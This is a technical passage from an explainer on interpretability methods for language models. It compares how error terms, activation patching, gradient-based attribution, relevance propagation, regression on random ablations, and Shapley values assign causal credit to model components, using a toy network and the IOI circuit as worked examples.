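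Removing the error terms is a severe test of the features. Without the error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest cases. We still can't tell from it which features are missing, because a small error in an early layer can grow until it changes the answer.

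The remaining policy is to list the error terms as parts and give them a share. Samuel Marks and colleagues did a version of this in their 2024 work on *sparse feature circuits*, which are made of autoencoder features. In their default set-up, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, an error term could enter the circuit as a node if its estimated effect was large enough. Attribution graphs include an error node for every layer and position, and the error nodes' total share is one minus the replacement score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise treats each transcoder's error as a source of influence in its graphs.

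Giving error nodes their own share of the credit is the most informative policy, because it shows where an explanation has failed. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain where the refusal came from. Leaving the errors in as unlisted constants would have produced the same refusal and hidden the problem. But an error node's share does not explain the error, because the graph omits how the error depends on the prompt in the real network.

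The remainder should also include what researchers choose to leave out. Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score fell from 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes to 0.70 for one of 55 nodes and 0.58 for one of 27. The simplified diagrams in their paper show even less. They deliberately did not score these diagrams, which often omit dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter score, which counts features as explained only if the researcher has placed them in labelled groups. That score is closer to what a reader learns from the final diagram.

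### Neurons and weights as the parts

Error terms exist because learned features only approximate the network. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so all the neurons in a block together reproduce its output exactly. The only remainder in a circuit made of neurons is the neurons it omits.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found a small neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are", for example) in Llama 3.1 8B, although researchers had expected neuron circuits to be too large to be useful. About 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. With the best method for ranking parts, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the values in an MLP block's output instead of the neurons inside it,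 which requires circuits about 100 times larger. The result covers simple, templated sentences, and a circuit of MLP neurons does not explain what the attention heads do.

One can also divide up the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a correction for whatever they miss, which training keeps small. This correction is again a remainder, but it belongs to the model's weights and is the same for every input.

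Braun and colleagues' method also requires that, on a given input, removing any combination of the unneeded parts, and not just all of them together, leaves the output unchanged. This includes removing parts only partly, and the training searches for the most damaging combinations. Suppose two parts cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing either one does harm. Removing them only together would suggest that neither matters, but this method counts both as important. Braun and colleagues report that it achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders do. It also divides attention layers into parts that span several heads, which attribution graphs with frozen attention cannot do.

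### Smaller remainders and larger dictionaries

A smaller remainder doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, because we can always shrink the remainder by naming more parts. For example, a graph that includes every MLP neuron has a replacement score of 1 (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*), but it doesn't simplify the MLP blocks at all.

Zhuo and colleagues found a milder case among their four transcoders for Qwen3-8B. The transcoder with the least accurate reconstruction left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, yet it had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the others. Their own method had the highest score with 360, which is better evidence of improvement because it used fewer features than the second-place transcoder.

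The total number of features in the dictionary also matters, even if few are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general feature that promotes the word "during" and found none that was active on all twelve of their test prompts. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting how it would respond to changes in its features.

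Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this number rose from 9,800 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features to only 22,000 in one of a million. Most of the recurring features closely matched single neurons in the smaller dictionaries, and nearly half did in the largest. The other 978,000 features are hard to regard as parts of the model if a different random start would have replaced them.

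An explanation can also reconstruct a block more accurately without capturing more of what affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders better than neurons on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a block and added a trained linear correction. The result reconstructed the block less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's output probabilities better. Some of what the transcoder removed from the unexplained remainder therefore made little difference to the model's predictions.

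Larger dictionaries find some recognisable concepts that neurons miss. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, whereas the top text for the best-matching neuron almost never did. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as separate features.

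## Scoring components one at a time

Faithfulness and the replacement score each describe a whole explanation. The most direct way to assign causal credit to one component is to change it and measure how much the behaviour changes. Researchers do this in several ways, which give different results even on the toy network.

### Removing a component and restoring it

The *removal score* of a component i is what the full model loses when an experimenter ablates i and leaves everything else running:

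removal(i) = F(M) − F(M without i)

Removing one component at a time shows whether the behaviour needs that component while all the others are working. In the toy network, A and B each score 0 (15 − 15), C scores 12 (15 − 3) and D scores 3 (15 − 12).

The *restoration score* starts from the opposite end. The experimenter ablates everything, then switches on i alone:

restoration(i) = F(i alone) − F(∅)

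This shows whether the component can produce any of the behaviour by itself. A, B and C each score 0, and D scores 3.

Neither measure gives A or B any credit, although removing both lowers the score by 12. Removal misses them because each can replace the other. Restoration misses them, and C as well, because C can't affect the score without A or B, and neither of them can affect it without C. The two measures agree on D, whose effect doesn't depend on the other components.

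Researchers usually run these tests on language models by *activation patching*, which copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run is a removal test with a resampled reference value, and copying in the other direction is a restoration test. Researchers often express restoration as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

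patch score = (F(patched) − F(corrupted)) / (F(clean) − F(corrupted))

A component that restores 3 out of 15 has a score of 20%. Like faithfulness, this fraction can be below 0 or above 1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

Restoration by patching gives a component more credit than switching it on while the rest stay off. The copied output already contains the work of earlier components, so patching in C's clean output would restore all 12 points. Later components can also respond to the patch. If C reads only from A and B, patching in A's clean output gives C the input it needs, so A scores 12 as well. B scores 12 for the same reason. The four scores are then 12, 12, 12 and 3, which add up to 39 in a network whose full score is 15. A high score from this test shows that the component's output carries the needed information, but an earlier component may have computed it.

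Patching can still miss a component that has an effect only in combination with another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the head does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron brings back the answer, and removing either the head or the neuron eliminates it.

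The toy network's removal scores add up to the full score of 15 only by coincidence. Without B, removing either A or C would lower the score by 12, and the removal scores would add up to 27. *Accordion* (2026) measured a similar excess in a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.02465, while removing all three together raised it by only 0.00807. For sets of three neighbouring layers, the joint increase was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate increases. For layers spaced four apart, it was 96% to 103%. Within one model, the sum of one-at-a-time scores can therefore nearly match the joint effect for some sets of components and far exceed it for others.

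### Direct and total effects

Removing an attention head changes the output in two ways. The head no longer adds directly to the final logits, and later components that read its output compute something different. The removal score includes both changes, so it measures the *total effect*. The *direct effect* is only what the component itself adds to the logits.

We can calculate direct effects without removing anything. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the model turns it into logits by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed vector for each word. If we keep the rescaling factor σ from the normal run, the direct effect of component i on the logit difference is

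direct(i) = o(i) · (u(right) − u(wrong)) / σ

where o(i) is the component's output and u(right) and u(wrong) are the vectors for the two answers. Together with the contributions of the embedding and any constant terms, these scores add up exactly to the logit difference. In the toy network C gets 12 and D gets 3, but A and B get nothing because they act only through C. They would still get nothing if we deleted B and made A indispensable.

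Even when contributions add up exactly, each component's share depends on which total is used, because many contributions are negative. In Oskin's model, 53 neurons and attention channels were enough to reach 90% of the net total for a typical prediction, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of the same contributions' absolute values.

*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit, measures effects along chosen routes. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three random names, but only along routes to the logits that did not pass through another head. These routes could pass through MLP blocks, so this effect is slightly broader than the direct effect defined above. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, and replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it. They called the first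 three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers. They then patched routes into the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method to test claims about any set of paths. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish two cases that look the same when we patch whole components. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result.

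A component's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, even though we might expect removing the component to also disrupt whatever depends on it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two effects for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers, mainly because later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the removal. The direct effect therefore measures what a component contributes in the normal run, and a large one doesn't imply that the model would lose much without the component.

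### Faster estimates from gradients

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Patching single neurons in the models that Li and Subramani studied would take hundreds of thousands of runs per input.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes as that output changes:

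attribution(i) = (a(i, corrupted) − a(i, clean)) · ∂F/∂a(i)

The gradient comes from the clean run, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. If an output would fall from 7 to 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the score is −2.5. This is correct if the score is linear between the two values. But if the score is flat once the output is above 6, the gradient at 7 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero, even if falling to 2 would greatly reduce the score.

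The estimates add up to the total change if the score is a linear function of the components and no signal passes through two of them in turn. Neither condition generally holds in a language model.

*Integrated gradients* reduces the problem of flat regions by averaging the gradient over many points between the two states. To apply it to the toy network, we can let each component take any value from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and write the score as

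F = 12c(a + b − ab) + 3d

This matches the original table whenever all the values are 0 or 1. The gradient for A is 12c(1 − b), which is 0 both when everything is on and when everything is off. If we turn up all four components together, each with value t, the gradient becomes 12t(1 − t). It rises to 3 at t = 1/2 and averages 2 as t goes from 0 to 1. A therefore gets 2, and the same calculation gives 2 to B, 8 to C and 3 to D.

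These scores add up to 15, this time not by coincidence. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes along a path add up to the difference between its ends, F(M) − F(∅). The match is guaranteed only if the score is smooth, we use enough points along the path, and the components we score are the quantities we vary.

The version researchers commonly use to find circuits, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), does not meet the last condition. As Li and Subramani describe, it moves the model's input in steps from corrupted to clean. It averages each component's gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the change in the component's output. The components change only because the input does, so their scores need not add up to the total. If a signal passes through an early head and then a late one, both can receive full credit for it. *Localizing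 Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes variants that score components from variants that score the connections between them.

### Passing credit backwards

Another group of methods starts with the output score and divides it among the components that produced it, then divides each component's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the prompt. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* uses rules designed to keep the total the same at every layer. The relevance of an activation a is a × ρ, where the coefficient ρ collects everything passed back from later layers. The rules treat attention weights and rescaling factors as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals, the rules give each half the credit.

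Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used these coefficients to improve attribution patching. Their method, *relevance patching*, replaces the gradient with ρ:

RelP(i) = (a(i, corrupted) − a(i, clean)) · ρ(i)

RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching. The conserved quantity is relevance, which is the activation a times its coefficient ρ, but RelP multiplies ρ by the corrupted activation minus the original one. An activation of 7 with a coefficient of 0.5 has a relevance of 3.5. If the corrupted value is 2, its RelP score is −2.5. If the corrupted value is zero, the score is −3.5, which is the relevance with its sign reversed. Conservation therefore determines the sum of RelP scores only when the corrupted values are zero, and only within one layer, since every layer passes on the same total.

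*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents *Unpack*, a method that starts with each component's direct effect and needs no second prompt. It divides an MLP block's credit among its neurons and an attention head's credit among the positions the head reads from. It then passes these shares back to the earlier components that supplied the inputs. For attention, a third of the credit goes to whatever determined the head's query, a third to whatever made a position's key match it, and a third to the content the head moved. The credit eventually reaches the input tokens.

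Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4. Their sum is 1, so their proportional shares would be 500% and −400%, and repeating this over many layers could produce enormous scores. Unpack therefore divides each contribution by at least 0.8 times the sum of their absolute values, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 69% and −56%, so only 14% of the credit passes back. The total is conserved only where contributions mostly have the same sign. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions against a prediction were a median of seven times the net total. He counted neurons and single attention channels, whose contributions may partly cancel within a whole head or block. If much cancellation remains between heads and blocks, Unpack will often lose credit as it passes back.

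### Learning the scores from random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry took a different approach with COAR, which stands for component attribution via regression. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), they ablated many random sets of components and recorded the model's score for each set. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the score from which components were on:

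predicted score = b + w(1) × on(1) + w(2) × on(2) + …

Here on(i) is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The constant b and the weights w minimise the squared error, and each weight is the credit for one component.

For the toy network, we can fit the formula to all sixteen subsets instead of a random sample. The weights are 3 for A, 3 for B, 9 for C and 3 for D, with b = −3. A gets 3 because switching it on adds 12 in a quarter of cases, those where C is on and B is off. The weights add up to 18, although the full network's score is 15. They are guaranteed to add up to the full score only if the components' effects are additive. The formula correctly predicts 15 for the full network, but when only A and B are off, it predicts 9 and the true score is 3.

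The table compares the toy network's scores under the different methods.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Restoration, all others off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Restoration by patching | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 39 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients over the components | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Linear fit to all subsets | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

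Three methods give scores that sum to 15, but they do not all divide the credit the same way, so a correct sum does not prove that the division is correct. The integrated-gradients scores equal this network's Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is its gain averaged over every order in which the components can be switched on.

Shah and colleagues tested whether COAR's weights could predict the effect of removing new random sets of components. One test used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 *filters*, the small pattern detectors they treated as its components. They fitted the weights for each image to 100,000 ablations, each removing 5% of the filters. The score was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. On new sets of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured scores. The best alternative, adding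 up removal scores, had an average correlation of 0.34.

This is a large improvement, although the test favours COAR because it removes sets of the same kind as those used for fitting. The advantage does not depend entirely on that match, since for a smaller classifier the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of components removed rose from 10% to 15%. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the number of runs required makes COAR hard to use on large language models. Shah and colleagues did apply it to two small language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, and report that its weights were predictive there too.

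### Checking the scores against interventions

Jafari and colleagues compared the fast estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching correlated at 0.006 with the measured effects, while RelP correlated at 0.956. Attribution patching also did badly on the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the block whose removal reverses the IOI answer. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

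The methods can disagree even if they are highly accurate on one task. Li and Subramani scored components with both EAP-IG and RelP on the same examples, and the average rank correlation between the scores was 0.36. If both methods closely approximated the same patching effects, their rankings would agree much better, so at least one of them must often be inaccurate.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked Unpack against the IOI circuit. When they traced credit back from each type of head, the type that Wang and colleagues had identified as its source appeared at least 95% of the time, usually among the top three. These rankings excluded the first layer, whose components receive high credit whatever the prompt. On control sentences with three different names, the known circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often. First-layer components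 appeared about as often as before, so their high credit on IOI sentences is poor evidence that they do anything specific to the task.

Oskin's September 2026 results show how direct effects can favour late layers. The later half of his model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the sixteen highest-scoring components from each half changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Late layers write more directly to the output, whereas early components often act through later ones, as A acts through C. The comparison covers one model, and Oskin says other models do not always show this pattern.

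Direct credit was more informative about single components. Deleting one with less than 5% of the credit for a prediction lowered the predicted word's logit by about a third of a unit, while deleting one with more than 15% lowered it by over two units. Direct credit was less reliable for sets of components. When Oskin deleted the top 4, 16 or 64 together, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed credit.

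A score that predicts ablations well may still be a poor guide to other interventions, such as editing. Researchers had used restoration scores to locate the layers where a language model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that these scores gave essentially no guidance about which MLP layer was best to edit to change the fact, and that edits could succeed in layers where the scores did not locate it.

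COAR's weights, by contrast, were useful for choosing edits. Shah and colleagues used them to select eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50. Ablating those filters cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. These edits were ablations, and COAR's weights are fitted to predict the effects of ablations. Hase and colleagues instead tested whether restoration scores predict the effect of rewriting a layer's weights, which is a different intervention from restoring its activations.

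## Sharing out effects that components produce together

Scoring components one at a time can't divide the 12 points that the toy network loses without A and B, because what A adds depends on whether B and C are running. The Shapley value accounts for this dependence.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the measure in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are components and the winnings are the score. If F(T) is the score when only the components in a set T are on, the Shapley value of component i among n components is

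φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that does not contain i, and |T| is the number of components in T. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the components before i are exactly those in T. The second is what i adds when it joins T. The formula therefore gives the average amount that i adds when we switch the components on one by one in a random order.

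For the toy network, we can leave D out of the orders because it adds 3 wherever it comes in the order and never changes what the other components add.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

With D's 3, the shares add up to 15. Four requirements, the *axioms*, determine them completely:

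- Efficiency: the shares add up to F(M) − F(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that would add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a component that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a component's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

To see how the axioms fix the shares, we can write the toy score as a sum of products, where each letter is 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is off:

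F = 12ac + 12bc − 12abc + 3d

Only A and C can receive credit for the first term under the dummy axiom, and they get 6 each by symmetry and efficiency. In the same way, B and C get 6 each from the second term, A, B and C get −4 each from the third, and D gets 3 from the last. Additivity lets us sum these, so A and B each get 6 − 4 = 2, and C gets 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. We can write any score over on/off components as a sum of terms like these, so no other division satisfies all four axioms.

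### Three treatments of the unexplained parts

The calculation above assumes that we know all four components. An investigator who has found only A and C must decide how to treat the rest of the network before she can compute any shares.

| Treatment of B and D | A | C | Rest | Total divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Counted as one further player | 2 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Left running | 0 | 12 | – | 12 |

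With B and D removed, A and C add nothing separately but 12 together, so they split the 12 equally. With B and D running, the score starts at 3, C raises it to 15, and A adds nothing. If B and D are treated as a single player that is either fully on or fully off, A adds 12 only when the players are added in the order C, A, then B and D, which is one of six possible orders.

A's share ranges from half the total to nothing, even though the network stays the same. A named part's share depends on how the experimenter treats the unexplained parts, so the share is ambiguous unless she also reports that treatment. Counting the unexplained parts together as a single player helps by showing how much credit the explanation leaves unassigned.

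That treatment gives A and C the same shares as the full calculation, but only because B is the sole unexplained component that interacts with them. If the network also contained a second copy of B, A would get 1 and C would get 9 in the full calculation over all five components. They would still get 2 and 8 if D and both copies of B were counted as one player. An investigator who doesn't know what is in the remainder can't tell which case applies.

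### Signed scores for pairs

The *interaction* between two components is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. With a set T of other components already on, it is

I(i, j | T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

For A and C with nothing else on, this is 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12, since neither has any effect without the other. For A and B with C on, it is 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12, since turning on the second adds nothing once the first is on. Researchers usually interpret a positive interaction as *synergy* and a negative one as *redundancy*.

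The interaction also depends on T. For example, the interaction between A and C falls from 12 to 0 when B is turned on. The *Shapley interaction index* averages over these contexts, much as the Shapley value does, and gives 6 for A and C, 6 for B and C, and −6 for A and B. These signs are sensible for the toy network.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that such scores can fail when three parts work together. Their example is the XOR of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If we replace even one input with a random value, the output averages 1/2 whatever the other two are, so all three inputs are needed to determine the output.

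Some indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair a score of zero here because they keep the effect of a triple separate from the effects of pairs. The Shapley interaction index instead spreads the triple's effect over the pairs, giving each pair +1/4 when the answer is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. By the usual reading of the signs, the same inputs would be complements in half of all cases and substitutes in the other half.

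Aghilar and colleagues claim this exact failure only for one small function, not for every network. A report that included scores for triples would show the effect that the zero pair scores miss. The sign changes partly because they computed the pair scores from the output, but their own alternative from the prediction error. A Shapley interaction index computed for the reduction in error would be +1/4 for every pair in every case.

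### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Their alternative replaces the single signed number with three quantities for each component. They start from the component's gain, F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T), in every possible context T. Let π be the gain when all the other components under study are off. Then

unique U = the smallest gain in any context

redundant R = π − U

synergistic S = the largest gain in any context − π

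The three add up to the largest gain. Each of the three XOR inputs has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, because an input reduces the error only when both of the others are present. For the toy network the results are:

| Component | Smallest gain | Gain alone (π) | Largest gain | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
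| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A and C have identical profiles, although the full network needs C and does not need A. B can replace A completely, but A's redundancy is zero because R compares the worst case with the gain from a component on its own, and A on its own gains nothing while C is off.

A's redundancy with B appears only in the scores for pairs. Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its largest negative one. A and B have a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 12, while A and C have a synergy of 12 and a redundancy of 0.

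These profiles also depend on the background. If C were part of an unexplained remainder that we left running, A would add 12 on its own and nothing once B was on. Its profile would change from 0, 0 and 12 to 0, 12 and 0, which indicates pure redundancy. The largest gains in the table equal the scores from restoration by patching, and like those scores, they are not shares of the total.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

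Aghilar and colleagues applied this method to ten heads of the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. They measured the average logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of the ten heads on each of five samples of 30 sentences. They switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over 30 sentences containing three different names, and left the MLP blocks running.

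In this experiment, π measures the effect of turning a head on while the other nine are ablated. U and the largest gain are the extremes of that effect across all 512 on/off settings of the other nine.

| Head | Class | Gain alone (π) | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |

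Head 8.6 raises the logit difference in every setting, by between 0.320 and 1.815. Head 10.0 lowers it when the other nine heads are off but raises it by 0.783 in the best setting. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, in which a name mover needs the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention to the right name.

Wang and colleagues had found head 10.0 by patching it alone while the rest of the model was running. Aghilar and colleagues describe the head as nearly invisible to single-head patching, but this is true only of the test they used, which restores one head while nine others are ablated.

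Head 9.6 is harder to interpret. Depending on the setting, it raises the logit difference by up to 0.191 or lowers it by up to 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues list it as a name mover, then explain its negative U by calling it a backup or "anti-name-mover", although Wang and colleagues assign those roles to other heads. Later heads may compensate when 9.6 is off, which would hide some of its contribution, but compensation alone does not show that its role has changed.

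They repeated the analysis with 26 heads, 23 of which are in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The gain from head 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017. They don't state how they treated the heads outside the ten in the first run. If those heads had been off in both runs, the gain should have stayed about the same, since head 8.6 would have been the only head on each time. So they seem to have left those heads running in the first run, and head 8.6 seems to have needed some of them. The toy network's problem also occurs in this real model, where the credit for a named head changed because the experimenters treated other heads differently.

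The scores for pairs changed as well. The table gives averages over all pairs of each kind.

| Pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

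The last two rows match what we would expect from the IOI explanation, at least in the ten-head run. Induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads, as A feeds C, and the duplicate token heads carry the same signal by a second route, as B does.

The first row conflicts with the paper's caption, which describes pairs within a class as dominated by redundancy. With ten heads, pairs of name movers have more synergy than redundancy, and so do pairs of S-inhibition heads. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly larger for both. The S-inhibition row gives the cleaner comparison because it covers the same six pairs in both runs, whereas the larger run counts a fourth head as a name mover.

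The S-inhibition pairs' maximum synergy was lower in the larger run. Apart from differences between samples of sentences, a complete search over more subsets would not have lowered it, so the larger run presumably covered only some of its 67 million subsets.

The redundancy figures also call for caution because the method detected redundancy much less well than synergy when Aghilar and colleagues tested it on artificial data with eight inputs whose roles they knew. Its scores correlated at 0.978 with the true uniqueness of single inputs and 0.912 with the true synergy of pairs, but only 0.261 with the true redundancy of pairs. That test sampled subsets and used a trained network, so the redundancy correlation may not carry over to the full count of ten heads.

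### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that a fair way to divide winnings is not necessarily a good way to explain a model. Their argument is about a model's inputs, but most of it applies equally to components.

Kumar and colleagues first question additivity, because they doubt that the sum of two games means much in general. Without additivity, we could divide the toy score equally among all components that ever add anything, giving each 3.75, and still satisfy the other three axioms. In circuit research, such sums are often meaningful because researchers average the logit difference over many sentences. Additivity ensures that a head's share of the average is the average of its shares on the sentences, which is a good reason to keep it.

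The drawback of accepting additivity is that every interaction is then split equally among its members. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average zero, they all get the same share, even if one is much larger than the rest. The equal shares of A and C when B and D are off also result from this equal split. They show that both components were necessary, but not how the two differ.

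Symmetry and efficiency cause problems when components are duplicates. If A and B were a single component, it and C would get 6 each. As separate components, A and B get 2 each and C gets 8. Splitting one component into two interchangeable copies has lowered their combined share from 6 to 4, though the network computes the same thing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same point for a duplicated input, showing that the single version's share equals neither one copy's share nor the sum of both.

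One response is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the toy network, A and B compute a result that C uses, so C would always come after both and receive all 12 points. But if we counted only the orders in which C comes first, C would get nothing and A and B would get 6 each. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation. For a transformer, the order of the layers is at least known, though it is unclear why the earliest sufficient component, or the last necessary one, should receive the credit.

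Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing the credit at all. They borrow an example from earlier philosophical work, in which a beetle's wings grow long if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. This matches the toy network without D, with the mutations as A and B and the temperature as C. When asked why this beetle's wings are longer than another's, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. The Shapley value does rank C first, with 8 points to 2 each for A and B. But the question is which factor made the difference, and C's removal score identifies that directly. A's 2 points measure something else, its average contribution over imagined orders.

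A related objection concerns which combinations of inputs Shapley values average over. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes functions in which an input that is irrelevant to a prediction has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. An input is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem partly to averaging over sets of inputs that an explanation should exclude.

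If the outcome is yes-or-no and switching a component on never spoils the answer, a component that belongs to no minimal sufficient set never adds anything, so the dummy axiom gives it zero credit. The objection applies to networks with components that do harm, such as the IOI circuit, which has two negative name movers.

Many of the combinations also put the network in states unlike any that occur in normal use. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model has learned little about such states, so its behaviour there may be irrelevant to the case we want to explain. Aghilar and colleagues reply that their quantities are defined as the effects of interventions, so they are meant to measure behaviour in unusual states too. This makes the quantities well defined, but it doesn't show that we can learn much about a head's effect in the intact model from its effect with nine others ablated.

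### What the shares fail to predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues raise a mathematical objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They ask whether the score a method gives an input shows how the model responds to changes in that input. They consider every method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, and which treats each input separately when the model is a plain sum. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients both qualify.

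They measure success by *sensitivity*, the chance of detecting a given behaviour when the model has it, and *specificity*, the chance of not reporting it when the model behaves in some specified other way. Both are worst cases over all the models considered. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

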